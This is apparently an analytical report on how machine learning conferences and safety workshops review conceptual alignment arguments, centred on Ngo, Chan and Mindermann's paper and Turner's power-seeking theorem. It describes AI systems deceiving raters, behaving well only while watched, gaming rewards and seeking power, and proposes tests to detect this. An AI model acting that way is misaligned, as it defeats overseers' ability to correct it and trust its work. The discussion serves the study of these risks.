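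The chairs acknowledged that ten passages is a very small sample. Even if Pangram flags none of the ten, its true flagging rate for that kind of editing could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A single wrongly flagged window would not put a paper over the cut-offs, which require most of its windows to be flagged. But an author who runs a whole paper through the same editing tool will tend to get similar prose throughout, so many windows in that paper could be wrongly flagged.

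### Has argument become cheap to produce?

A position paper is almost entirely prose, whereas someone who submits a dataset has to build it as well as describe it. A language model can therefore do much more of the work on a position paper, which is the simplest explanation for the gap between 28.2% and 2.1%. The chairs also thought that something specific to the track, which they did not identify, was partly responsible, along with a broad increase in AI use.

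However, the gap overstates the difference between the tracks. AI writing is common in both, with 70.5% of position papers and 43.7% of datasets papers scoring 50% or more. A position paper was about fifteen times as likely as a datasets paper to score 90% or more in 2025, but less than five times as likely in 2026. The growth in submissions is not unusual either, since ICML's main track doubled over the same period. FAccT (2026) grew more slowly, by 21% to 985 papers.

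Pangram scores only text, so a low score on a datasets paper does not show that the data or the code took much human effort. Requiring experiments doesn't keep out careless AI use either. The Decoder reported that the detection company GPTZero, which was promoting a citation checker at the time, found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In a position paper that ICML accepted in 2026, Belinda Mo argues that autonomous research agents will produce experimental results that no person can verify.

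Text that looks like an argument has clearly become easy to produce. The chairs accepted that an author could use AI responsibly, by checking every line and using it only to rephrase human ideas. But they complained that reviewers cannot tell such a paper from one that nobody checked, and so end up doing the checking. At three reviews each, the 301 papers that the chairs acted on would have needed about 900 reviews, in a track that had lost a third of its reviewers the year before.

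This is a particular problem for conceptual work on alignment. Readers can easily miss a gap in a fluent argument, such as a missing premise between what present systems do and what future ones will do. The author also has no code or data to show as proof of effort, so drafts are the nearest substitute. The chairs expect an audit trail like the one they demanded in the appeals to become the default in future years.

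### The 2026 decisions

NeurIPS has not published how many position papers it accepted in 2026 or how the appeals turned out. Its October newsletter, which came out after the decision date, gives figures for tutorials (19 chosen from 62 proposals) and journal papers (88 accepted) but not for the position track (NeurIPS, 2026).

The AI-related rejections left at most 791 papers under consideration, or 668 if every appeal failed, and withdrawals and other desk rejections will have reduced that further. A pool of that size would produce between 50 and 65 accepted papers at the pilot's 8% acceptance rate, or between 160 and 195 at the main track's 2025 rate.

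## Do reviewers still want experiments, and can an argument about future systems satisfy them?

Before position tracks existed, anyone with a conceptual argument about alignment had to get it accepted by a main track. Two well-known papers did so, one with a pair of small experiments and the other with a theorem, which gave reviewers something to check. Critics continued to dispute whether those results applied to AI systems that nobody has built.

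### A rejection at ICML and an acceptance at ICLR

In 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, posted an essay, *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He wanted to explain the alignment problem to people who know machine learning. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann helped him turn it into an academic paper. The final version, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which ranks with ICML and NeurIPS.

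Ngo and colleagues assume that developers will build AGI much as they built ChatGPT, by training a large network on a huge body of data and then adjusting it with human feedback. The first of their argument's three steps is that a system that knows enough about its own training can work out which faults its raters will miss and commit only those. When raters penalize the faults they do catch, the system learns to commit subtler ones.

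A system trained on ratings learns whatever aims went along with high ratings across many tasks. If raters' scores are often based on false beliefs, one such aim is to be as convincing as possible, because that would earn more reward than telling the truth.

The third step is that power, in the form of money, influence and freedom from correction, helps with almost any aim. A system that plans ahead would also predict that behaving well during training makes people more likely to deploy it and makes training less likely to change its aims. It could therefore behave well until deployment and then stop. The whole argument is speculative because it forecasts what a kind of training will probably produce.

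The three submitted the paper to ICML 2023, a year before ICML opened its position track. Ngo wrote on Twitter that ICML had told them it allowed position papers, but that the paper's key concerns were too "speculative" and it was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a forum post that mocks the paper, quotes his message. It also quotes ICML's criteria at the time, which told reviewers to judge results on how far authors had "objectively established" them "and/or" on their potential impact. Under that wording, a paper could have qualified on potential impact alone.

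*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a friendlier but still critical essay about the paper, adds that the reviewers liked it and the chair overruled them. Neither account comes from ICML. If the essay is right, the reviewers were willing to accept an argument of this kind, but the chair was not.

### What changed between the versions

Ngo and colleagues had anticipated the complaint in their December 2022 version. They granted that readers might find the approach "too speculative to be productive" but gave three reasons for it. Nobody understands the principles behind large neural networks well enough to vouch for them as engineers can vouch for a bridge. New abilities tend to appear unexpectedly as networks grow. And scientists discussed "energy" and "computation" informally long before anyone defined them precisely. Ngo and colleagues included no experiments of their own in that version.

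By September 1, 2023, Ngo and colleagues had added two tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to their paper. In the first, they asked it questions about its own architecture and training. Other researchers had written the questions and got inconclusive results from earlier models. GPT-4 answered 85% correctly without seeing any worked examples. In the second, they showed it news articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It classified every article correctly, and when they removed the explicit dates, it still used other clues in the text.

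Both tests address only the premise that a system can know about its own situation. A model that can tell old news from new has one of the abilities it would need to tell training from deployment. But Ngo and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only whether GPT-4 could spot text from outside its original training data. Neither test shows that GPT-4 uses what it knows to misbehave, or that it has any lasting aims.

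The rest of the revision made the paper read less like a warning. In the 2022 abstract, Ngo and colleagues wrote that misaligned AGI "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", and they described how this might happen in a section of the main text. For the ICLR version, they cut that sentence and moved the scenario to an appendix. They also renamed "deceptive reward hacking" as "situationally-aware reward hacking", and added a note that they mainly contribute conceptual analysis of existing findings, "as is typical for ICLR position papers".

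The sequence of versions can't establish that the two small tests made the paper publishable, because ICLR also had different reviewers, the most alarming material had moved to the back, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had meanwhile made the subject feel less remote. Still, ICLR's main track accepted a paper that described itself as mostly conceptual and whose experiments supported only a small part of its argument. A commenter on Ngo's original post wrote that, as far as they knew, the paper was the first high-level case for misalignment as an existential risk at a major machine learning conference.

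### Turner's theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which NeurIPS published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues had already taken the main track's other route by proving a version of the claim in Ngo's third step.

They defined the power of a state (a situation the system can be in) as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, which assign scores to outcomes. Ngo and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward function statistically tends to move towards states with more power.

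Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left, which leads to a single final outcome, or right, where it can choose among three. Each of the four outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to score highest, so in three cases out of four the robot does best by turning right. The average score is 1/2 for the left outcome and 3/4 for the best of the three on the right. If the left outcome is being switched off, the robot does better by staying on under most randomly chosen goals.

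A reviewer can check a proof of this kind line by line without any experiment. But the theorem covers ideal strategies for random goals, while developers choose rewards on purpose and training produces imperfect systems. Later papers extended the result to some imperfect strategies and to agents with learned goals. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* questions the assumption that goals are random, arguing that how much power a system seeks depends on what the power is for. For example, someone who wants to be a good father needs some resources for his children, but he doesn't want endless amounts.

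Turner later wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of a widespread idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward. He was questioning whether the theorems applied to real systems, and a reviewer would not have caught that problem by checking the proof.

### Why reviewers ask for evidence

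Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a general case for evidence in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They wanted papers to offer intuitions but keep them clearly separate from conclusions supported by evidence, to rule out rival explanations, and to avoid words with misleading connotations. Alignment arguments can fall short on all three. For example, words like "deceptive" and "power-seeking" suggest a scheming person, and that image may lead a reader to accept the conclusion. Steinhardt evidently didn't think these risks ruled out the subject, since Ngo and colleagues took their diagram of a system that behaves well only during training from his later work.

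Plausible stories are also easy to write. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* describes one in which AI systems enter the economy much as ordinary workers do, and make plans without a strong desire for power. In another, slightly misaligned systems gradually take over firms, supervise one another and leave people with no way to intervene. The essay treats both as consistent with the mechanisms that Ngo and colleagues describe, and expresses uncertainty about how likely the second is. A reviewer can't use evidence that fits both stories to choose between them.

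The essay mainly objects to the claim that systems will learn aims broad enough to threaten civilisation. Ngo and colleagues support this claim partly by analogy with a single species, humans, who evolved to seek the approval of their neighbours and now sometimes seek the approval of millions. The essay asks for an explicit theory that would justify generalising from present evidence, and for the predictions that follow from that theory. This demand is more useful than "do an experiment" because an author can meet it with an argument.

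Evidence also helps other people find mistakes. The 2025 position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* listed prominent papers that reputable researchers had publicly contested, including one on privacy that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. Experiments and awards don't rule out errors, but an experimental paper makes a specific claim about what a method does, which a critic can test. Turner's essay describes how, without such tests, people can speculate for years on mistaken assumptions and then choose research problems based on that speculation.

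### Why tests on present models can mislead

Ngo replied in his original essay that evidence about AGI is hard to get before somebody builds it. If AGI might be catastrophic, people have to think about it beforehand, with whatever they have. Direct evidence is missing partly because AGI hasn't been built yet, and a reviewer who waits for such evidence may get it only from the catastrophe that the paper is meant to prevent.

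Tests on weaker systems can also mislead researchers about stronger ones. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers put examples with false labels into a model's prompt. Smaller models often ignored the false labels, but larger ones followed the pattern and produced more falsehoods. Someone who tested only small models would have reported that false labels were a minor problem.

Another of their examples involves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. In a case like this, further evaluation of the same kind adds to the false reassurance.

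In a 2026 position paper on ICML's list, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" that researchers test. They argue that researchers mean several different things by alignment, and that something that improves it in one sense can be counterproductive in another. An author who is asked for an experiment must therefore choose a proxy and argue for that choice.

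People who take AI risk seriously disagree about how much research should focus on existing systems. Ngo thought the most valuable research would probably reason in detail about how alignment techniques carry over to AGI, rather than concentrate on early versions of the problems in existing systems. One commenter under *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* weakly disagreed and compared the problem to the first controlled nuclear reaction. In the commenter's view, researchers already understood the chain reaction well enough and now needed control rods and instruments, which they would find by working closely with real systems.

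Another commenter considered parts of the argument separately, saying that researchers could already study systems that learn the wrong goal, since weak versions happen all the time, but probably couldn't study high levels of situational awareness. About a year later, Ngo and colleagues reported testing GPT-4 for early forms of situational awareness. Which premises are testable changes over time, so an author should claim that "no experiment can bear on this" about one premise at a time.

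It is easy to count only the bad behaviour of present models, or only the good, and either is unfair. An author who cites a model's misbehaviour as a warning about future systems has to give good behaviour some weight too, or explain why it deserves none.

### Small experiments built around an idea

Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez defends a position between these two in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (ICML 2026). Diaz-Rodriguez complains that reviewers reward high benchmark scores and difficult theorems, and so turn away simple ideas from people without large budgets. As a remedy, Diaz-Rodriguez proposes going from an idea to a signature to a tailored experiment.

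In this scheme, an idea is a claim about how or why a system behaves, with a stated range of cases where it applies. A signature is the measurable pattern that the idea predicts in a modern model. A tailored experiment tests for that pattern and includes a control where it should be absent.

Diaz-Rodriguez illustrates the chain with a hypothetical study of the idea that language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is a similarity between prompt and output that rises with prompt length. To look for it, a researcher cuts prompts of 10 to 200 tokens (word fragments) from 200 private documents and gives them to three openly available language models. An older kind of network, which lacks the mechanism behind the idea, serves as the control. A flat or falling trend would count against the idea. A reviewer might demand longer prompts and the newest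 commercial models, but Diaz-Rodriguez replies that this would add cost without insight.

Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers of conceptual work to check that an idea is specific enough for "data, simulations, or counterexamples" to contradict it, and not to demand large experiments when the main contribution is conceptual. Diaz-Rodriguez also addresses the objection that researchers can unconsciously tune a small targeted test until it confirms their story, answering that explicit signatures and controls can make such tests as rigorous as broad benchmarks.

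This would have helped Ngo and colleagues with their GPT-4 tests, which were small and aimed at one premise, but it helps less with the rest of their argument. In the hypothetical study, the author can leave larger models to future work because the idea is not specifically about them. An alignment argument's main claim is often about larger models, so a reviewer who asks about scale is asking about the conclusion.

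Diaz-Rodriguez also looks for patterns that hold on average and tolerates some exceptions, which is reasonable for a claim about what usually happens. But a worst-case argument may concern a single failure in a million uses, which an average would hide.

ICML's 2026 list suggests that position papers can succeed with or without experiments. Marshalkin tested 14 models to argue that software for estimating age from a photograph cannot identify people, while Jha and colleagues drew distinctions between concepts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted curves to existing measurements to argue that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially and to predict that growth will reach an inflection point and then slow. Later measurements can count for or against that prediction. The list does not show how many papers without experiments ICML rejected.

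### What could refute the ratings argument?

In its simplest form, the ratings argument is that a system trained on human ratings might be seeking good ratings instead of good work, and might fail wherever raters cannot check. One clear failure would confirm this, but no finite set of good results can refute it, because the system might still fail on a task that hasn't been tested.

Statistics can narrow the gap only if the tested tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that matter. If a system completes 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. Here the sample is not fair, because the argument is about work that raters cannot check, and they can only score tests they can check. A system that recognises tests would also make the sample unrepresentative, because it could behave differently on them.

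Nor does good work on checkable tasks shift the odds between a ratings-seeking system and an honest one, since both would produce it.

The claim can still be scientific and publishable. Glukhov uses much the same logic as the ratings argument in another 2026 ICML position paper. He argues that finite data can never settle whether two trained systems behave identically, and draws conclusions about how people should track and regulate models. But if no good result can count against a claim, a developer has no way to learn that the worry was misplaced, so a reviewer can fairly want more.

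### A version that could turn out wrong

An author could instead write the argument as a conditional, with its assumptions stated:

> Suppose developers train systems mainly on people's ratings, raters regularly give high marks to some kinds of faulty work, and the systems can tell which work raters can check. Then, as the systems become more capable, the work that raters cannot check will increasingly fall short of the best the systems could do.

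A researcher looking for an early sign needs tasks with a hidden answer key. Suppose the system writes programs, raters get ten minutes to judge each one, and a long set of automatic tests, which the raters never see, establishes whether it works. The researcher can then track the gap between the share of programs that raters approve and the share that work. If raters approve 80% of a small model's programs and 75% work, the gap is 5 points. If they approve 92% of a larger model's programs and 77% work, the gap has grown to 15 points, and most of the apparent improvement is in how the programs look.

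Training on ratings removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the others, so hidden faults would accumulate even if the system wrote the best programs it could. A growing gap would therefore not be enough to show that the system could do better. To test this, the researcher can tell the system, on some of the tasks, that the full tests will decide its score. If its programs then work more often, it was already able to do better. As a control, the researcher can train a second copy on the hidden tests instead of on ratings. That copy should perform about the same whether or not it is told that the full tests will decide its score.

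Finding no such difference in increasingly capable models would weaken the argument, provided those models can point out the raters' blind spots when asked. Otherwise, the result might only mean that the models were not yet able to exploit their raters.

Some evidence already supports the assumptions. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that human raters were supposed to reward for grasping a ball. It learned to put its claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. In a 2026 position paper on ICML's list, Kasneci and Kasneci tested two leading language models as tutors and found that they sometimes abandoned correct answers when a student cited their notes as an authority or asked not to be told they were wrong. This shows a tendency to give answers that win approval, but it doesn't test the conclusion, because an expert could easily check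 those answers.

Ngo and colleagues cite similar earlier results from Perez and colleagues in 2022 and Sharma and colleagues in 2023, who found that language models trained on human feedback matched their answers to a supervisor's stated views, whether or not those views were true. None of this evidence shows whether ordinary training on ratings gives a system a lasting aim of pleasing its raters, or whether such a system would behave well throughout training and change only after deployment.

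### What the rewriting gains and loses

Opponents of the rewritten argument can say which step they reject. They might reject the second assumption because they expect AI assistants to help raters check harder work, or accept all three assumptions but reject the conclusion because they expect good habits to carry over to unchecked work. Reviewers can assess each assumption separately, and developers learn what to measure. At least the factual part of the argument also meets ICML's 2026 demand for a falsifiable position.

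But rewriting the worst-case argument as a conditional drops its claim that a safety plan must not depend on the failure being absent. If the researcher runs the experiment on ten models and doesn't find the failure, the forecast is weaker. But a system that didn't believe the announcement about the hidden tests, or that recognised the set-up as an experiment, would have produced the same result. A developer who concluded from this result that the failure could be ruled out would be making the inference that the worst-case argument warns against. The conditional also covers only one route to failure, whereas the original argument covered any route.

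An author can recover some of this by making a claim about the tests instead of the system, namely that present tests on checkable work cannot tell a ratings-seeking system from an honest one. One team could test this claim by deliberately training some models to seek ratings, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking a second team to pick them out. If the second team succeeded reliably, that would count against the claim. An author could still object that deliberately made examples are easier to find than ones that arise by accident, but further experiments could address that narrower dispute.

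### Recommendations

The conclusion that developers should not rely on ratings for work nobody can check is a recommendation. No experiment can refute it directly, but evidence can remove the reasons for it. Suppose extra checking costs $1 million and would prevent a failure costing $10 billion. If the estimated chance of that failure is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 million, so the checking is worth the money. If new evidence lowers the estimate to 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $100,000, which is less than the checking costs.

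Some people would make the same recommendation at either figure because they think nobody has the right to run such a risk. Ngo and colleagues come close to this view when they call deploying power-seeking AGI "an unacceptable risk", whether or not anyone can forecast the specific strategies it would pursue. A reviewer can ask for evidence that a system would seek power, but whether the risk is acceptable is a moral question that the author has to answer with moral reasons.

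## What do safety workshops accept?

Safety workshops are open to conceptual arguments, and some invite position papers. But the programmes of several consist mostly of experiments, methods and proofs, and technical papers won best-paper awards at three of these workshops between 2022 and 2026. Workshops are most useful to authors who want quick criticism of an unfinished argument from people who know the subject.

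### How a workshop gets its place

A workshop starts as a proposal from a few researchers for a one-day event. For NeurIPS 2026, organizers had three pages to describe the workshop and two to describe themselves. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, the workshop chairs, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues (2026), asked them to explain why the field needed the workshop now, which problems they hoped to see solved, and how it would differ from the hundreds that NeurIPS had already hosted.

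Competition for workshop slots has grown quickly. NeurIPS accepted more than half of all workshop proposals in 2022 (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). In 2026 it accepted fewer than a quarter, even though it spread the workshops over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR accepted as many workshops as its venue had rooms for (ICLR, 2026). ICML now accepts a smaller share of workshop proposals than of main-track papers.

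| Conference | Proposals considered | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

NeurIPS recruited 353 reviewers in 2026 and gave each workshop proposal to at least two of them. The chairs then balanced the programme across research areas. ICLR obtained at least three reviews per proposal. ICML used no outside reviewers. Its two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette (2026), wrote in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that one of them read each proposal and discarded any with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers. About 70 remained, and the chairs thought all of them would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, read them again and chose partly by "our personal taste as scientists". At least 60 of the original proposals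 had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and only a handful of those were accepted.

Two people's taste can therefore determine whether ICML has a suitable workshop for a particular alignment argument in a given year. In 2026 the two chose "Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: What Counts as Trustworthy?", along with workshops on technical AI governance and pluralistic alignment (AI that serves people with differing values).

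After the selection, organisers write their own calls for papers and find their own reviewers. NeurIPS does not tell them what a paper must contain, and its rules are mainly about fairness and timing. Organisers must handle submissions through OpenReview and announce decisions by September 29. Neither they nor their doctoral students may submit papers to their workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues also want organisers to recruit enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three papers.

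The conferences' stated aims for workshops suit conceptual work. ICML wants topics to lean towards new ideas and open problems, and Zamzmi and colleagues praise past workshops that helped to "explicitly contrast competing frameworks, and clarify essential questions". A purely definitional paper fits poorly in a position track, but it could be what workshop chairs hope for.

### What the calls invite

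Three safety workshops in 2022 invited conceptual work in different ways. SafeAI (2022), a workshop at AAAI's conference, aimed to explore new ideas from theoretical and practical, short-term and long-term perspectives, along with ethical and legal issues. This scope left room for arguments about future systems.

The AISafety (2022) workshop, held in July at a joint meeting of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and its European counterpart, invited "theoretical, experimental and position papers" on equal terms. Its suggested questions included how to develop "paradigm shift articles about AI Safety", which is unusual because it concerns a kind of writing as much as a subject.

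The NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety in December 2022 offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster (*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, 2022). To qualify, an author had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them. The organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks.

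The second prize rewarded conceptual reasoning, but as an addition to other research. *ML Safety Newsletter 5* (2022) described it as a prize for papers that discuss how they relate to reducing catastrophic or existential risks. The organisers seem to have had in mind papers that present, say, a new method for detecting unusual inputs and add a few pages on why it matters for advanced AI. A paper that was entirely an argument about risk might have been eligible, but neither description is aimed at such papers.

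ICML hosted the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Its organisers saw it as a belated sign that universities were beginning to treat the field as legitimate. They invited any work that would bring researchers closer to a principled understanding of what happens inside models. They also welcomed less standard submissions, including position pieces, software, negative results and explanations of earlier work. The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited work on theoretical foundations as well as methods, tools and evaluations.

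The technical AI governance workshop, which ICML hosted in 2025 and 2026, has a more practical focus. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei define the field as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance, such as evaluations, safeguards and access controls. They argue that the field needs a workshop because it lacks a consistent venue of its own. Their description doesn't mention position papers.

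At another ICML 2026 workshop, a sponsor encouraged work on a subject without favouring a method. Trustworthy AI for Good's *ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026) announced a special theme on cooperation among AI systems and between AI and people. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for a prize for the best paper on that theme and for some authors' travel. Papers could be as short as two pages, which is enough for a definition and one argument but rarely for a convincing experiment.

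Safety topics at NeurIPS 2026 are spread across specialized workshops on agents, the security of language models, child safety and other subjects. None of the listed workshop titles refers to AI safety in general. One series, Agents in the Wild, had its second edition at ICML in July and will have its third at NeurIPS in December.

An author with a general argument about alignment therefore has to connect it to a specific topic. The ratings argument could go to "Can We Trust the Judge? Building Reliable Evaluation for Language Models" or "Who Verifies the Agents?". For either workshop, the author would probably have to say less about AI in general and more about how raters fail.

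### Papers at the 2022 machine learning safety workshop

*Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, by Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, set out a programme covering four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness means keeping systems reliable in unusual or hostile conditions, monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour, and systemic safety means using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks.

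None of the first 18 papers in the programme is purely conceptual. Three rely mainly on theorems, and the other 15 report experiments, a survey or new methods. If the order of the list is arbitrary, purely conceptual papers made up at most 15% of the whole programme, at the 95% confidence level.

Even papers on philosophical subjects included data or proofs. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes considered whether developers should align AI to a process of moral reflection instead of to people's present beliefs. They surveyed about 1,000 workers in the United States. Respondents disagreed strongly about questions such as abortion, and many said their views would not change even if they changed their minds about the relevant facts. Yet most approved of society choosing policies by some process of reflection, such as democracy or a debate between well-intentioned experts, even when told that the process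 had reached the opposite of their own view.

The three then ran a second survey designed to disprove the finding, which held up in ordinary cases but weakened in others, such as when the people making the decision had opposing moral or political beliefs. A survey like this shows what people would accept, but deciding whether reflection is the right target for AI requires moral argument.

The paper closest to a position paper is "The Reward Hypothesis is False", by Skalse and Abate. The reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. Skalse and Abate describe three natural classes of task and prove that no single reward that depends only on the present situation can express them.

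One class involves risk aversion. Suppose a cautious gambler can win $100 in each of two rounds. Winning the second round matters less to her if she won the first. A reward that depends only on the current round must assign the same value to winning the second round either way, so it can't capture her caution unless the description of the round also records her earlier winnings.

Skalse and Abate's title makes a claim about how researchers should think about goals, and it would satisfy ICML's later rule that a title state the position. They supported the claim with a proof that reviewers could check, as Turner did for his claim about power. Turner also had a paper at the workshop, in which he and two colleagues proposed a formal criterion for limiting an AI system's side effects and tested it in two simple simulated worlds.

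The workshop's talks left more room for general argument, but only invited speakers gave them. David Krueger spoke about why attempts to specify goals fail, and Sam Bowman gave a talk called "What's the deal with AI safety?". Accepted papers appeared as posters in two 45-minute sessions, so a newcomer with a conceptual argument could present it only to people who stopped at the poster, not to the whole workshop.

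A best-paper award also went to technical work. Griffin, Skalse, Hammond and Abate won it for a reinforcement learning paper on penalties that keep a system from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Two of the winners also wrote the paper on the reward hypothesis.

### Papers on language models and governance

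The workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), also at NeurIPS, gave six accepted papers a ten-minute talk each. Most of their titles in SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* describe a finding or a method. One paper reports a failure to find images that get past the safeguards of several models at once, and another is about choosing examples to make language models fairer.

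A third is "Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback". It reports experiments related to the ratings argument, and a conceptual version of that argument would compete with papers like this for a talk. The organisers of a workshop on responsible AI are likely to find both interesting, but only the experimental paper would give the audience a result.

Conceptual papers did better at ICML's second technical governance workshop. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had six papers there, which MIRI describes in its *Summary* (2026). Two of them rely on reasoning and existing evidence.

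Peter Barnett argues in one of these that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI by waiting too long. They may eventually want to stop developers from building more dangerous models, but by then specialised chips may have spread widely, better algorithms may have made restrictions harder to enforce, and someone may have released a model that can automate AI research. Barnett therefore recommends steps that preserve governments' ability to intervene, such as tracking chips, developing ways to verify compliance, and sharing information between the United States and China.

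This argument is speculative, but its conclusion is modest. A reader who doubts that governments should restrict AI can still accept that they should be able to. Someone could object that the preparations have drawbacks, or that a government with the tools to restrict AI will be tempted to use them too early. A reviewer can assess those objections before the future systems exist.

Aaron Scher's paper is about restrictions on AI research. States might want these because better algorithms make AI more capable even without more chips. Scher examines more than 20 ways for states that distrust one another to check compliance, but doesn't recommend a particular restriction. The methods include international search warrants and automated reviews of training code, with a person involved only when necessary. He singles out protection for whistleblowers as easy to introduce because it needs no technical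 research.

Robi Rahman's paper, by contrast, shows what a simulation can add to an argument of this kind. Some governments regulate AI by the amount of computation used to train a model, so they have to be able to find the hardware. A developer might escape notice by spreading the training over many small sites. Reasoning alone can establish that this is possible, which would be enough for a worst-case argument, but Rahman also estimated the cost. With less than $4 billion of hardware in small sites, a developer could exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the highest threshold now in force. A regulator can compare that cost with what developers are able to spend to judge how much the loophole matters.

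MIRI's other three papers are about technical methods for checking what chips are doing. One of them, by Naci Cankaya, won the best-paper award. Inspectors could check a data centre's records by repeating its calculations, but different machines may round numbers differently and produce slightly different answers. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide information in the differences. Cankaya showed that recording the details of the original set-up lets inspectors reproduce the answers exactly, even on different hardware.

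### Does an open call lead to conceptual papers and prizes?

These cases do not show that a more welcoming call brings in more conceptual papers. The two clearest examples, by Barnett and Scher, appeared at a workshop whose own description focuses on technical analysis and tools. The 2022 workshop offered $50,000 for reasoning about existential risk, yet none of its first 18 papers was purely conceptual.

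What a workshop accepts probably depends more on who submits than on what the call for papers says. MIRI has a team that studies how governments could control AI, and much of that work is argument. The 2022 workshop appealed to machine learning researchers, who could add an explanation of the risks to technical work they were already doing. The subject also matters, because a government can use a list of ways to verify a treaty even if nobody has tested them, while a list of ways a future system might deceive its raters is harder to use without some idea of which are likely.

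For each of three workshops, only one best-paper award is known, and it also went to a technical paper. SafeAI gave its 2022 *Best Paper Award* to He, Leon and Belardinelli for a method of making reinforcement learning safer. The programme committee nominated the papers with the best review scores, and the workshop chairs then voted. A conceptual paper would therefore need high review scores to reach the chairs' vote.

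Three awards are too few to establish a bias. If one in ten of the strong candidates at each workshop had been conceptual, technical papers would still have won all three awards about 73% of the time by chance. If half had been conceptual, the figure would have been about 13%. The result would be easier to interpret if organisers reported how many conceptual papers they received and rejected. NeurIPS requires organisers of returning workshops to tell the chairs how many papers they received and accepted, but it does not include those numbers in its list of accepted workshops.

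### What an author gains

Workshops give authors a decision faster than the NeurIPS position track, where authors had to wait twenty weeks. NeurIPS suggested that its 2026 workshops close submissions on August 29, a month before the deadline for decisions. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML planned to decide within five weeks, and a 2025 workshop on private AI governance allowed two weeks, according to its call for papers.

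Reviewers who work on alignment are also less likely to mistake a worst-case argument for a forecast, and more likely to know whether an argument is new. Authors can then discuss the argument with people at the poster and quickly clear up misunderstandings. In the 2025 NeurIPS position track, authors had no way to correct a reviewer's misunderstanding.

The timing suits an author who wants to publish the full paper later. NeurIPS, whose workshop papers are all non-archival, holds its 2026 workshops from December 11 to 13. If ICML keeps its late-January deadline, the author will have more than six weeks after the workshops to revise the argument for the position track.

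It is harder to take a conference paper to a workshop than to take a workshop paper to a conference. Zamzmi and colleagues do not want workshops to present work that has already appeared at a machine learning conference, although the private governance workshop welcomed published papers. Authors also have to check each workshop's policy on proceedings. SafeAI published its 2022 papers in an open online series, which may have left their authors less free to publish the same work again.

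### Light review and a friendly audience

A NeurIPS workshop submission is supposed to get as many reviews as a main-track paper, but the organisers have only weeks to collect them. This short review period is a particular weakness for conceptual work, because reviewers reading quickly can easily overlook a missing premise, and no failed experiment will reveal it later. The organisers also set their own standard for acceptance, and NeurIPS lets them decide whether to put accepted papers online.

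The people at a specialised workshop may also share the author's assumptions. Barnett, Scher and Rahman all had papers at the first technical governance workshop too, according to its programme, *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025). Lisa Soder helped organise both editions, and Kevin Wei, who had a paper at the first, helped organise the second. New fields usually grow this way, and NeurIPS asks workshops to build communities, but a group that meets every year can stop questioning the premises that brought it together.

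Most people at a safety workshop would probably accept that a system might learn to seek good ratings. They might discuss only remedies and never ask the author how likely the failure is. Researchers who expect good behaviour to carry over to unchecked work may well be at a different workshop, since Sydney alone will host 48 over two days.

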